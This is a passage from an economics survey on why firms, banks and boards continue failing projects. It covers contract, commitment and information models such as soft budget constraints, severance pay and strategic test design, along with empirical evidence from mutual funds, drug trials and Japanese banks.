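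Stulz describes this incentive to take risks at lenders' expense as the main cost of debt in Jensen and Meckling's paper. The incentive depends on the firm being close to insolvency. If the firm had another 100 in the bank, the lenders would be repaid whether or not the project continued, so the owners would bear the whole loss of 10 and want to stop.

A bonus scheme can have the same effect in a firm without debt. A manager who gets a tenth of any further profit but pays nothing towards a loss expects to gain 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 by finishing. If the manager also paid a tenth of any loss, finishing would cost the manager 1 on average.

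Managers who gamble in this way prefer long shots. A version of the project that paid 50 with probability 0.6 would have the same expected payoff of 30, but the indebted owners would expect 6 from it instead of 18. A manager who simply enjoys the work has no such preference for risk. So if managers of struggling firms switch to riskier versions of their projects, limited losses are a more likely explanation than private benefits.

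### Why the funder pays again

In the cases so far, better-informed funders would have refused to provide the money. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) describes funders who know that a project is bad and still pay to finish it.

In their model, a bank lends to entrepreneurs without knowing which of them have good projects. Every project needs an investment of 1 to start. A good project finishes quickly and makes a profit. A slow one has returned nothing after the first period and needs another 1. Suppose it then returns 1.5. By the time the bank finds out that a project is slow, it has already spent the first 1. Paying another 1 to get 1.5 back gains it 0.5, so it should pay. But the whole project costs 2 and returns 1.5, so the bank would have done better not to fund it at all.

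The entrepreneurs know from the start whether their projects are slow. They have none of their own money in the projects, but they get private benefits, such as perks, experience or whatever they can divert to themselves. Suppose an entrepreneur with a slow project gains 0.2 if it is finished and loses 0.1 if the bank ends it early. If the bank could convince entrepreneurs with slow projects that it would never pay twice, they would not apply. But they can see that once the first 1 is spent the bank will want to continue, so they apply and the bank rescues them.

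If good projects return 1.4 and 70% of applicants have one, the bank earns an average of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.13 per applicant. If it could commit to refusing second loans, only applicants with good projects would come, and it would earn 0.28 per applicant in the original pool. If fewer than about 56% of applicants had good projects, a bank that couldn't commit would lose money on average and stop lending, so the good projects would go unfunded too.

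The second loan is the first-best decision when the bank makes it, and the first loan was sensible given what the bank knew, so neither is an escalation error. Because the bank follows the textbook rule of ignoring sunk costs, nobody believes its threat to stop lending. It lacks commitment, the ability to bind itself now to a later decision that it may then want to change. Better forecasts or less stubborn managers at the second stage would not help. Threatening to punish entrepreneurs for hiding a slow project might not work either, because the bank may need them to finish it.

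### Splitting the money between lenders

Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a bank can commit to stopping slow projects by not having enough money to refinance them. If the first bank has only 1 to lend, a second bank has to provide the rest and will want a share of the return. The first bank then has less reason to monitor the project, though monitoring would raise the return. The second bank can't observe the monitoring and expects little of it. If the expected return drops from 1.5 to 0.9, refinancing no longer pays, and people with slow projects stop applying. Poor monitoring, ordinarily a weakness, here makes the threat to stop credible. Having several lenders can also help because it is harder to get them all to agree to a rescue.

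The disadvantage is that some slow projects are worth having. A project that needs two payments of 1 and returns 2.6 is better than one that needs a single payment of 1 and returns 1.4, but entrepreneurs who expect trouble getting a second loan will choose the quick one. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can end up with small banks and short projects or with large banks and long projects, and that large banks and long projects can be better for everyone. They suggest this might explain why British and American companies seemed more focused on the short term than German and Japanese ones.

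Dewatripont and Maskin developed the model to explain what the economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint, the expectation of firms in socialist economies that the state would cover their losses. Most explanations were political, such as the state's wish to avoid unemployment. In their model, the state rescues firms because it has the money and rescue is profitable. A government that also cares about the entrepreneurs will rescue even more of them. If a slow project would return only 0.9, a profit-seeking bank would refuse to pay another 1, but a government that also counted the entrepreneur's private benefit of 0.2 would agree. Maskin (1996) notes that Western economies seemed much less prone to the problem but were not immune.

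A company's board can be in the same position as the state. If it has plenty of cash and judges each request on its merits, division managers can start projects that they expect to run late. Cash makes requests harder to refuse here too, but the managers Jensen describes waste the money, whereas the bank in Dewatripont and Maskin's model profits from the second loan.

### Paying for bad news

When only the manager knows that a project is failing, the firm could pay the manager to reveal it. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news*, found that such payments work but weaken the manager's incentive to make the project succeed.

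In their model, a manager first decides how hard to work, then privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it to the firm, which can cancel the project. The firm cannot observe the manager's effort or make the manager pay for failures.

Suppose a manager who works hard is equally likely to get an encouraging test result, which puts the project's chance of success at 0.7, or a disappointing one, which puts it at 0.3. If the manager coasts, the chance is always 0.1. The manager dislikes working hard as much as losing 2. If the firm finishes every project and pays only for success, a bonus of 5 is enough to induce hard work, because working hard raises the chance of getting the bonus from 0.1 to 0.5, an expected gain of 2.

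A manager who gets a disappointing result still has a 0.3 chance of earning the bonus, and that chance is worth 1.5. The firm must therefore pay at least 1.5 for an early warning. But a manager who coasted can also collect the 1.5 by giving a truthful warning. Hard work brings an average of 2.5 in pay for an effort of 2, leaving only 0.5, so the manager will coast. To prevent this, the firm has to raise the bonus for success to 10, and the payment for a warning then has to rise to 3.

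The manager's average pay doubles from 2.5 to 5. Stopping after bad news saves the firm 10 half the time, or 5 on average, so the firm gains 2.5 after the extra pay. The table adds managers who also get a private benefit if the project is finished.

| Policy | Bonus for success | Payment for a warning | Average pay | Firm's expected gain after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish every project | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
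| Pay for warnings, no private benefit | 10 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Pay for warnings, private benefit of 3 | 10 | 6 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Pay for warnings, private benefit of 6 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Once the private benefit exceeds 5, warnings cost the firm more than they are worth. The firm then has to rely on what managers will say without being paid, or on inspection by someone else.

Levitt and Snyder show that a firm should pay a manager the most for success, less for a warning and the least for failure without a warning. The firm can do without a warning by letting the manager choose between stopping for a fixed payment and continuing for the chance of a bonus, as long as it won't later overrule the choice.

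The firm has to pay extra because it cannot learn from a cancelled project whether the manager worked hard. If the firm uses the warning only to prepare for failure, for example by licensing another company's technology while the project continues, it still sees the result, and the original bonus of 5 is enough. The manager then loses nothing by telling the truth, so the firm pays nothing extra for the warning.

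Levitt and Snyder conclude that a firm should commit to finishing some projects it expects to lose money on. Suppose finishing after bad news would lose only 4 instead of 10. Stopping would then save an average of 2, less than the extra 2.5 in pay, so the firm would do better to promise never to cancel. But once a manager had reported bad news, the firm would be tempted to cancel. If managers expect that, the firm may be better off not asking for warnings. It might also make its promise more believable by moving the team off site with its own budget, or by keeping senior executives too busy to interfere.

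Continuing a losing project can therefore be part of a good contract, even though it looks like an escalation error. But the argument applies only to projects whose expected losses are small compared with the value of the manager's effort. Levitt and Snyder acknowledge that they had no systematic data to test the model, and offer anecdotes instead, such as consultants who can report bad news freely until they become responsible for the changes they recommended.

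### Severance pay

Inderst and Mueller (2010), in *CEO Replacement Under Private Information*, apply similar reasoning to a chief executive who learns before the board that someone else could run the company better. To make the executive work hard, the company has to make the job worth more than leaving it, which also gives the executive a reason to stay too long. Severance pay makes leaving more attractive, but pay on the job must then rise too, or the executive could put in little effort and collect the severance.

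Inderst and Mueller argue that it may be better to make staying unattractive for executives who expect poor results than simply to reward them for quitting. In the example, a bonus of 10 for success and nothing for failure is worth 7 to a manager with a 0.7 chance of success and 3 to one with a 0.3 chance. A salary of 4.9 plus a bonus of 3 for success is also worth 7 to the first manager but 5.8 to the second, who would therefore want almost twice as much to leave as under the bonus-only contract.

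In the working paper of the same title, Inderst and Müller (2009) point out that a steep bonus, which makes an executive's pay jump at a certain profit level, creates a strong incentive to falsify the accounts. They find that a scheme resembling share options, in which pay rises gradually above a threshold, limits this incentive. But options also reward risk-taking, so an executive who can choose a riskier strategy, which their model does not allow, may prefer to gamble rather than leave.

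Even the best contract leaves in place some executives who should go. To persuade the last few to leave, the company would have to pay more to everyone who leaves, and it would gain almost nothing because those few are nearly as good as their replacements. A legal cap on severance pay would leave more such executives in place.

Critics object that severance pay rewards failure. Shareholders of Walt Disney sued the company over the $130 million it gave Michael Ovitz after 14 months, and the British government held an inquiry into such payments in 2003. The objection partly holds even in the model, where an executive who shirks still collects severance. But executives in the model can always keep their jobs by staying silent, so the company pays only those who reveal that they should leave. In a real company, a payment due on any dismissal would also go to an executive who hid bad news until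 the board found out. To encourage early warnings, the company has to pay executives more if they come forward than if the board catches them.

The company also has to fix the amount in advance and keep to it. Once an executive has done the work, the board may want to offer more if the executive is reluctant to leave. In the example with a bonus of 10 and a warning payment of 3, hard work is only just worthwhile. If managers expect the board to add 1 to the warning payment, coasting is worth 4 and hard work is worth 3.5, so they coast. Inderst and Müller suggest that independent directors and the fear of bad publicity may help boards resist such "golden handshakes".

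*Managerial turnover and entrenchment* reports that the share of S&P 500 companies with a severance agreement for their chief executive rose from 20% in 1993 to more than 55% in 2007. The rise could reflect boards wanting executives to be frank, or executives gaining more influence over their own pay. Severance agreements also make it more expensive to dismiss an executive the board already knows is bad. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, estimates that removing such obstacles to dismissal would lower chief executives' average pay by 9.1%, because companies could rely more on the threat of dismissal and less on bonuses.

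Private information can keep executives in their jobs too long, but it can also lead companies to dismiss them too often, as in the model described in *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019). Inderst and Müller get the same result when the board has better information than the executive. The board then compares the executive's future pay with the cost of severance, and if keeping the executive is expensive, it may dismiss them even though they are still the best person for the job. In that case, higher severance pay can protect a good executive from dismissal.

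## What a board can learn from managers who want to continue

Paying managers to report bad news is expensive, so boards often rely on what managers tell them without extra pay. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko (2016), in *Timing Decisions in Organizations*, found that a board can learn a lot about when to end a project from a manager who wants it to run too long, provided the manager eventually wants to stop.

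### Honest advice that comes late

In one example, a chief executive must decide when to close a plant in a struggling region. The plant's manager knows more about its prospects but doesn't want to relocate, so prefers a later closing date. The manager can say "wait" or "stop" at any time, and nobody can check the advice. The chief executive keeps the authority to decide and makes no promises about how to use it.

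A simple example is close to one in the paper's appendix. Suppose the right date to stop a project is equally likely to be any moment in the coming year, written as a number from 0 to 1. The manager knows this date but would like to stop 0.2 later, or about ten weeks. The board's loss is the square of the gap between the right date and the actual stopping date.

If the manager says "stop" at 0.5, the board can work out that the right date was 0.3. It can't go back, and waiting longer would only add to the loss, so it stops at once. The manager has no reason to mislead the board, because the board will stop on the manager's preferred date if the manager recommends stopping then.

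The board should not wait indefinitely for this advice. If it has heard nothing by date t, the right date to stop lies between t − 0.2 and 1. The board's best estimate is the midpoint of that range, (t + 0.8)/2, which is later than t until t reaches 0.8. At 0.8 the estimate equals the current date, so the board should stop the project then, whatever the manager says.

Under this rule the manager's advice settles the date in 60% of cases, with a loss of 0.04 each time. In the other 40%, the project stops at 0.8 when the right date was somewhere between 0.6 and 1, for an average loss of 0.013. The overall expected loss is

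0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0133 = 0.029

The board would lose 0.040 if it left the decision entirely to the manager, and 0.083 if it had no information and stopped at 0.5.

### Why the board keeps to the deadline

At the 0.8 deadline, the manager of any project still running will ask for more time. Half of these projects should continue a little longer, but the board can't tell which. If it stops them all, it expects to lose 0.013 on each. Extending the deadline to 0.9 would raise the expected loss to 0.018, and waiting until the manager says to stop would raise it to 0.040.

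The board does not need to bind itself to the deadline in advance, because it will want to stop when the deadline arrives. Dewatripont and Maskin's bank, by contrast, could not keep a threat to refuse a second loan, because the loan was profitable by the time the borrower asked for it.

The deadline comes sooner if the manager wants a longer delay:

| Delay the manager wants | Deadline | Board's loss with advice and a deadline | Board's loss if the manager decides |
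|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 |

With a delay of 0.5, the advice comes too late to be useful, so the board does just as well by ignoring the manager. Delegation never helps, since handing over the decision and taking it back at the deadline would produce the same dates as listening to advice.

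The advice works because the manager gives it over time. If the manager instead made a single report at the start of the year, one who knew that the right date was 0.3 would be tempted to say 0.5, since the board would still have time to act on the truth. The board could then learn at most whether the right date falls in the first tenth of the year, and its expected loss would be 0.061. More detailed reports during the year would not help either. Grenadier, Malenko and Malenko prove in the *Online Appendix for Timing Decisions in Organizations* that "wait" and "stop" are enough, because the timing of the recommendation carries all the useful information.

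Their full model is about when to start an investment, though they report that the main results also hold for closing a plant. The board of an oil company can see the oil price, but only the regional manager knows how much oil a well contains. In their numerical example, the manager acts as if drilling cost 25% more than it does, and so waits for a price 25% higher than the board would. The board follows the manager's advice until the price is so high that all but the smallest 12% or so of possible wells would already have been drilled, and then drills regardless. A board can therefore tie a deadline to a public event instead of a calendar date.

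If a well might contain almost no oil and the manager's bias is not too large, the board never sets a deadline. It has full authority but always does what the manager recommends, so an outsider could easily think it negligent.

The board benefits if it might learn the truth from another source, because it may be able to act before the manager recommends doing so. The manager also speaks up sooner, because holding back is worth less when the board may find out anyway.

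### Managers who want to stop too soon

Some managers want to stop too early, perhaps because a better job is waiting. If such a manager's preferred date is 0.2 before the right one, the board can infer from an honest recommendation to stop at 0.3 that the right date is 0.5. That date is still ahead, so the board will wait until then. Knowing this, the manager no longer gives an honest recommendation.

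Grenadier and colleagues find that, in the case they solve fully, advice over time is then no better than a single report at the start. In the example, the board loses 0.061 if it relies on advice and 0.040 if it lets the manager decide. It can reduce the loss to 0.029 by refusing to stop before 0.2 and letting the manager decide after that. Handing over the decision works only if the board cannot take it back, because otherwise it would do so whenever the manager wanted to stop.

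### A deadline that moves with results

In Grenadier and colleagues' model, the manager knows everything from the start. In many projects, the manager begins only with a better estimate than the board, and both then learn from the results. *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation* (Guo, 2016) studies this case for a board that can commit to a rule but cannot pay the manager. Both see the successes, but only the manager knows how promising the project looked at the beginning. The manager also values success more than the board does.

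Write η for the net benefit of working on a good project divided by the cost of the work. If a bad project never succeeds, each side would like to stop when the probability that the project is good falls to

r / [r + (λ + r)η]

where λ is again the rate of successes and r the discount rate. In the earlier good-news example, η is 1 for the board, which gives the same cutoff of 0.25 as before. If each success is worth 1.5 to the manager instead of 1, the manager's η is 2 and the cutoff is 0.14. The manager would always like to continue about eight months longer than the board.

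The board can't learn how promising a project is just by asking the manager, because a manager with a poor project would claim it was good in order to get more time. Guo shows that the best rule is a deadline, with the manager free to stop or continue only until then. The table shows what would happen under a 20-month deadline if the project didn't succeed.

| Manager's estimate at the start | Board would want to stop after | Manager would want to stop after | Project stops after |
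|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 18 months | 26 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 30 months | 38 months | 20 months |

Guo proves that the best deadline lets the least promising project run too long and stops the most promising one too early. The board would still not want to change the deadline later. Grenadier and colleagues point out that it would want to if the manager preferred to experiment less than the board did.

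Good news extends the deadline. Suppose good projects average 1.5 successes a year and bad ones 0.5, so a success is evidence that a project is good, but not proof. Each success triples the odds that the project is good. Those odds take about 13 months without another success to fall back to where they were, so each success should extend the deadline by about 13 months.

This bears on the dispute between Adner and Levinthal, who wanted deadlines fixed in advance, and McGrath and colleagues, who objected that fixed criteria ignore what a firm learns. Under Guo's rule, the deadline responds to learning, but only to results the board can see for itself. A manager who has had no success cannot extend the deadline by proposing a new market. But the rule depends on everyone agreeing about what counts as a success, and Adner and Levinthal complained that managers can redefine success.

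### Just enough evidence

Managers often control how a project is tested as well as advising the board on it. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models a manager who starts out knowing no more than the board. The manager can decide when to test and how precise the test is, but can't hide or falsify the result.

In the running example, the chance that the project is good has fallen to 0.3, and the board will stop the project unless that chance rises to at least 0.4. Suppose the manager wants to finish the project whether or not it is good, and designs a test that every good project passes, along with 64% of bad ones. Out of 100 such projects, 30 good ones and about 45 bad ones pass. A project that passes therefore has a 0.4 chance of being good, which is just enough for the board to finish it. The other 25 are all bad, so the board stops them.

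The manager now finishes the project three times in four instead of never. The board gains nothing, because finishing a project with a 0.4 chance of success is worth zero to it. A perfect test would have been worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 to the board. Nobody lied about a result, and the board drew the right conclusion each time.

If more bad news then brings the chance back down to 0.3, the manager can run another test of the same kind. Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting" information. The manager stays quiet while the board is content to wait, and releases a little evidence whenever the board is about to stop the project. Orlov and colleagues suggest treating a long series of inconclusive tests as a possible sign of trouble, though tests of a difficult question can also be inconclusive when they are run in good faith.

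The board does better if the manager also wants to stop a project that is bad enough. Suppose a firm sells a medical device that has a 0.6 chance of being safe and will be obsolete in two quarters. Each quarter, a safe device benefits the public by 10 and a dangerous one harms it by 20. Leaving the device on the market this quarter is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so a regulator that expects to learn nothing will withdraw it now.

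If the regulator expects a conclusive test before the second quarter, waiting is worth −2 + 0.6 × 10 = 4. The firm will run that test if it would also want a dangerous device off the market by then, for example because lawsuits would cost more than it earned from sales. The regulator can therefore wait, but it will learn the truth late. A conclusive test today would have been worth 12, so the public loses 8 from the delay.

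If the firm would rather keep selling even a dangerous device, the regulator won't believe its promise to run a conclusive test. The firm instead runs a weak test now, which exposes a quarter of dangerous devices and passes every other device. A device that passes has a two-in-three chance of being safe, so leaving it on the market is worth zero to the regulator. The device stays on sale 90% of the time, and the regulator again gains nothing.

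Orlov and colleagues show that late but full disclosure is more likely when the manager's and board's preferences are closer and when the information is more valuable. It is less likely when the project already looks worrying, because a board close to stopping loses too much by waiting for a conclusive test, even if the manager would eventually run one.

The effect of the manager's bias depends on whether the board can check what the manager provides:

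| What the manager wants | Advice nobody can check | Tests everyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| To stop a little later than the board | Honest but late | Full disclosure, late |
| To stop much later | The board ignores it | Just enough evidence to prevent a stop |
| To stop earlier | Vague at best | Full disclosure at once |

The last row, the manager who wants to stop early, differs most. The board can't trust this manager's advice, but the manager can run a test, so the board waits for it. In Orlov and colleagues' model, such a manager can end up worse off than one who can't run a test.

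### Drug recalls and outsourced trials

Orlov and colleagues apply their model to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which monitors drugs after they reach the market and can have dangerous ones recalled. A manufacturer that doesn't bear the full cost of a harmful drug will want stronger evidence before a recall than the FDA does. It can't pay the FDA to delay a recall, but it can offer more tests as a reason to wait.

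The model predicts that a manufacturer will begin with noisy tests that are unlikely to uncover harm. If bad news accumulates, the manufacturer will run a highly informative test and, if it confirms the problem, recall the drug voluntarily. The model also predicts that the FDA will require tests of drugs that already look dangerous and recall some of them against the manufacturer's wishes, but let the manufacturer decide whether to recall drugs that appear safe. Orlov and colleagues support these predictions with anecdotes about particular drugs, which can't show how common the pattern is.

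The model may also explain why drug companies outsource trials to contract research organisations. A company that can't credibly promise a conclusive test next year may be able to sign a contract for one. The model predicts that outsourced trials will be more informative than in-house ones on average, but will come much later.

The company gains from this arrangement, but the regulator may not. Suppose a conclusive test brings the public a benefit of 6 whenever it comes, and each quarter of waiting does 2 in harm. The regulator would accept a delay of up to three quarters rather than withdraw the product now. A company that chooses the date will choose three quarters, when the harm from waiting equals the benefit of the test.

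*Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022) reaches the same result for a funder and a manager who controls what the funder learns about progress. The manager sets the interim report as late as the funder will tolerate, which leaves the funder with an expected payoff of zero. If the project is expensive relative to its benefits, the funder tolerates less delay, so the manager sets a date closer to the one the funder would have chosen.

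An independent tester protects a regulator or a board only if the firm does not choose when the test takes place. The regulator or board can set the schedule instead. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) models trials in which the researcher may stop at any time, but the principal, who relies on the evidence, can fix a stopping rule in advance, such as a budget or a review date.

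### What the board has to know

Both communication models assume that the board knows which way the manager is biased. Knowing the exact size of the bias matters less. If the board sets its deadline at 0.8 because it thinks the manager wants a delay of 0.2, but the manager wants 0.3, the board's expected loss is 0.057 instead of 0.054 with the right deadline.

The direction of the bias is more important. Suppose the board thinks the manager is equally likely to want to stop 0.2 too late or 0.2 too early. If managers recommend stopping at the dates they prefer, a recommendation at 0.5 means that the right date was 0.3 or will be 0.7, and the board can do no better than to stop. If the board thinks the manager is more likely to want to stop too early, it will wait, and managers who expect this will no longer recommend the dates they prefer.

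In Chen and colleagues' model, able managers sometimes quit too early, which gives boards some reason for doubt. A board can learn more about a manager by allowing some discretion. *Incentives, Information, and Dynamic Games* (Li, 2022) shows that a principal who doesn't know an agent's bias is more likely to learn it by leaving the agent more options.

The models also assume that the board wants to stop at the right time. Grenadier and colleagues note that a principal who is too eager to act can still reach the right decision with the help of an unbiased adviser. A board that would like to stop 0.2 early hears the manager recommend stopping at the right date, after its own preferred date has passed, and stops. But a board that wants to continue 0.2 too long will ignore an unbiased manager's recommendation and wait. If the manager wants the same delay, the two will agree, and the project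 will run too long without any dispute to draw attention to it.

Even a board that starts out balanced can come to favour continuing. In *Experimentation in Endogenous Organizations*, Gieczewski and Kosterina (2023) model an organisation whose members can leave. Failures make everyone more pessimistic, but they also cause the most cautious members to leave. Those who remain may continue the experiment forever despite mounting evidence against it. Directors who resign in protest could have the same effect on a board.

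Managers may also have to learn the truth about a project gradually and in private. Escobar and Zhang (2021), in *Delegating learning*, find that the principal then faces a trade-off between how much the agent learns and how soon the principal can use what the agent has learned.

Neither model lets the board pay for reports. Grenadier and colleagues find that simple payments don't remove the conflict, and Orlov and colleagues find that a board would choose not to offer a bonus for acting. But *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) allows much richer contracts.

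The assumption that boards can understand the evidence is harder to defend. In the running example, the board gained nothing from the test but lost nothing either, because it knew that 64% of bad projects would pass. Suppose the manager makes the test easier, so that 90% of bad projects pass, and the board doesn't notice. A project that passes now has only a 0.32 chance of being good, and the board will finish it at an expected loss of about 8. If directors can't judge a test and must rely on the manager's summary, they are again receiving advice they can't check.

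Managers can also fake results. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) models an agent who is searching for a success but can fake one, and a principal who decides how long to wait. The principal can gain by handing this decision to an intermediary who values the safe alternative slightly less than the principal does and so will wait longer. The agent then waits longer before faking a result, which leaves more time for a real success. If the intermediary values the safe alternative too little, the principal may be better off keeping the decision.

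## What experiments and company records show

Company records show when a firm abandoned a project and who was in charge, but rarely what the manager knew or wanted. A project that ran too long can look the same whether the manager was protecting a reputation or couldn't face the loss. Researchers therefore look for changes that should affect persistence under one explanation but not under another. For each explanation, the table gives the predicted effect on persistence if no other explanation applies.

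| Explanation | Others learn what the manager knows | A new manager takes over | The past cost rises by chance | Everyone already knows the manager's ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option value | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Reputation for ability | Errors end | Falls | No change | Errors end |
| Reputation for reliability | No change | Falls | No change | No change |
| Private benefits | Falls if the board can refuse the money | Falls if the newcomer gains less from the project | No change | No change |
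| Self-justification or loss aversion | No change | Falls | Rises | No change |

A change of manager is the easiest of these events to find, because companies announce it, but nearly every explanation predicts the same result. A chance change in how much a project has already cost is much rarer but more useful, because only the psychological explanations predict that it will have any effect. This is true only if observers know the change was due to luck.

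### Private information in the laboratory

In an experiment Paul Harrison and Adrian Harrell reported in 1993, participants playing project managers were more willing to continue an unprofitable project when they had both private information about it and an incentive to put their own interests first. In 2009 Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia, two of whom had helped write the original model of late discovery, published a test that also supported the idea that people persist more with failing projects when others lack their information.

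Experiments like these show that private information and a suitable incentive can produce escalation, but the experimenters supply the incentive, so the results can't show how often managers face one. Private information also can't explain all escalation. Most of Arkes and Blumer's students chose to finish the radar-invisible plane they read about, even though they had no private information and their careers weren't at stake.

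In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) ran an experiment with real payments. Participants made an initial investment in a project, then decided whether to invest more to continue it. The larger their first investment, the less likely they were to continue, which is the reverse of the sunk cost effect. The researchers found the usual effect when they used hypothetical scenarios.

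They offer two explanations for the reversal. One is loss aversion. The other is risk aversion combined with narrow bracketing, which means thinking about the money in the experiment separately from everything else one owns. To see how the second could work, suppose a participant starts with 20 and can pay 4 to continue, with an even chance of receiving 10. Someone who has already spent 2 has 18 left and would end up with 14 or 24, risking about a fifth of the money for a chance to gain a third. Someone who has already spent 15 has 5 left and would end up with 1 or 11. Many people would take the first gamble and refuse the second, although both have the same expected profit.

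The result complicates the psychological account, because psychologists also use attitudes to loss to explain the ordinary sunk cost effect. In that explanation, each further loss hurts less than the one before, so a person who has already lost a lot has less to fear from losing a little more. The theory can therefore predict that a large past loss makes people bolder or more cautious, depending on which part of it has the stronger effect, and this makes it harder to test.

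This result weakens the case for generalising from questionnaires to managers, but it doesn't establish that the sunk cost effect appears only in questionnaires. A participant who loses a few euros has no colleagues to face and no strategy to defend, and so has little need to justify the earlier decision. Economists still disagree about how robust the effect is, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) call it "elusive" in the subtitle of their experimental paper.

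### New managers and inherited mistakes

Fund managers make many comparable decisions with real money. Jin and Scherbina (2011), in *Inheriting Losers*, studied mutual funds that changed managers. They sorted the shares each new manager inherited into ten groups by recent performance. New managers sold the worst group at a higher rate than any other, even after allowing for how continuing managers traded the same shares at the time. The pattern was stronger when the new manager came from outside, and selling the losers improved the fund's performance.

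This suggests that the previous managers had held some of these shares too long. But Jin and Scherbina acknowledge that those managers may have been unable to ignore sunk costs or may have been protecting their careers. The model of late discovery doesn't fit especially well, because a falling share price is public, so holding the share can't hide it, although a manager could still hide the belief that the price won't recover.

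An and Argyle (2020) found that managers of US equity funds tend to sell both their big winners and their big losers, so they don't simply refuse to sell at a loss. This is compatible with the finding that new managers sell losers more often than incumbents do, because incumbents can still sell them often.

The evidence on chief executives is ambiguous in the same way. Weisbach found that companies sell more of their bad acquisitions after a change of management, and *CEO Investment Cycles*, by Pan, Wang and Weisbach, describes a similar pattern. Almost every explanation in the table fits these findings, even option value if the new chief executive has different information or beliefs. The sale might also have happened without the change, since a board that has decided to leave a market may hire a new chief executive to do it.

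### Drug trials at small and large firms

Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared firms instead of managers. They followed 235 cancer drugs that belonged to publicly traded firms and entered Phase I between 1990 and 2002. A drug must pass through three phases of human trials, each usually larger and more expensive than the last. "Early-stage" firms had little revenue and often only one or two drugs in development, whereas "mature" firms had many.

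Their argument is about private benefits. Suppose a successful Phase II trial is worth X and has probability p, the trial costs I, and the firm could sell the compound for A if it stopped. The first best is to go ahead if

pX − I ≥ A

A manager who gains b from keeping the project alive goes ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A

In the running example, with nothing to sell, a private benefit of 10 would lower the threshold for continuing from 0.4 to 0.3. The head of a one-drug firm may lose the company by stopping, so the private benefit, b, is large. An executive choosing among twenty drugs gets about the same private benefit from each, and so should pick the best.

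If that is right, small firms should start too many Phase II trials and get worse results from them. They should also do this more when they have cash, because outside investors would refuse to fund a bad trial. The table shows the results. The figures for the two groups of early-stage firms are calculated from the totals and percentages that Guedj and Scharfstein report.

| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms with little cash | Early-stage firms with more cash |
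|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Reached Phase II within two years | 45% | 51% | 76% |
| Of these, reached Phase III within three more years | 35% | 25% | 3% |

In Phase II trials, tumours shrank in about 12% of patients at mature firms, 6% at all early-stage firms and 4% at early-stage firms with more than $30 million in cash. The last figure in the table represents one drug out of 31, so the true rate could be much higher, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss.

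Having worse drugs would not explain why the small firms stopped fewer of them after Phase I, because a firm using the first-best rule would then stop more. Guedj and Scharfstein also found no sign that the small firms were pursuing bigger payoffs, which would justify going ahead at a lower chance of success. The small firms' drugs were about as novel as the others, and the seven they launched earned an average of $108 million in their third year on the market, compared with $204 million for mature firms' drugs.

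Another possibility is that stopping is worth less to a small firm. A large company can move its scientists to a better drug, while a small one may have nothing else for them to do. A is then lower, and the owners themselves would want to continue at a lower p. This could explain some of the gap between small and large firms, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between small firms with cash and those without, unless the firms with more cash also had fewer alternatives.

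The study can't separate private benefits from optimism, and Guedj and Scharfstein say that b, the private benefit in their model, can also stand for a manager's exaggerated hopes. Optimistic founders may also be better at raising money, in which case firms with more cash would be more likely to persist even if the cash weren't the cause. Managers may also persist to protect their reputations, because the head of a one-drug firm is judged almost entirely on that drug.

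Large firms also persist with failing projects, including ones based on other companies' ideas. In his doctoral thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance*, Guedj studied 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large pharmaceutical firms. Of these drugs, 447 came from alliances with the smaller companies that had discovered them. The large firms continued the alliance drugs more often than their own, and the alliance drugs succeeded less often. Guedj suspects that contracts made it harder for the firms to change course, which would account for the persistence without any of the explanations in the table.

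### Banks that could not afford to admit a loss

Peek and Rosengren found in 2005 that Japanese firms in poor financial condition were more likely to get additional bank credit. Troubled banks had a reason to lend to them, because a default would force the bank to show a loss. The practice was more common among banks whose reported capital was close to the regulatory minimum.

That last finding helps narrow down the motive. The consequences of reporting a loss depend on how close a bank is to a legal limit, whereas a banker's wish to justify an old loan shouldn't. As in Halac and Kremer's model, the banks had to consider how others would judge them, but here that included a regulator with the power to act as well as the market. Sentiment and self-justification may still have influenced individual loans.

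### When the price of an acquisition changes by luck

People who pay more for something usually expected more from it, so a link between past spending and later persistence is weak evidence that the spending caused the persistence. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) avoids this problem by studying acquisitions whose price changed after the buyer had agreed to the deal.

Suppose a company whose shares trade at $50 agrees to buy another company for two million of its own shares, a price of $100 million. During the three months or so that the deal takes to complete, the whole stock market rises and lifts the buyer's shares to $55. The acquisition now costs $110 million, but the buyer hasn't spent any extra cash, and its existing shareholders still give up the same fraction of the company.

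The buyer's own shares can also rise because investors like the deal, so Guenzel used only market movements. He adjusted them for how strongly the buyer's industry usually follows the market and subtracted normal market growth. He then calculated the change in cost, relative to the buyer's size, as

unexpected market return × fraction paid in shares × price / buyer's market value

When a buyer pays entirely in shares for a deal a fifth of its own size, a market return 10 percentage points higher than expected produces an increase due to chance equal to 2% of the buyer's market value.

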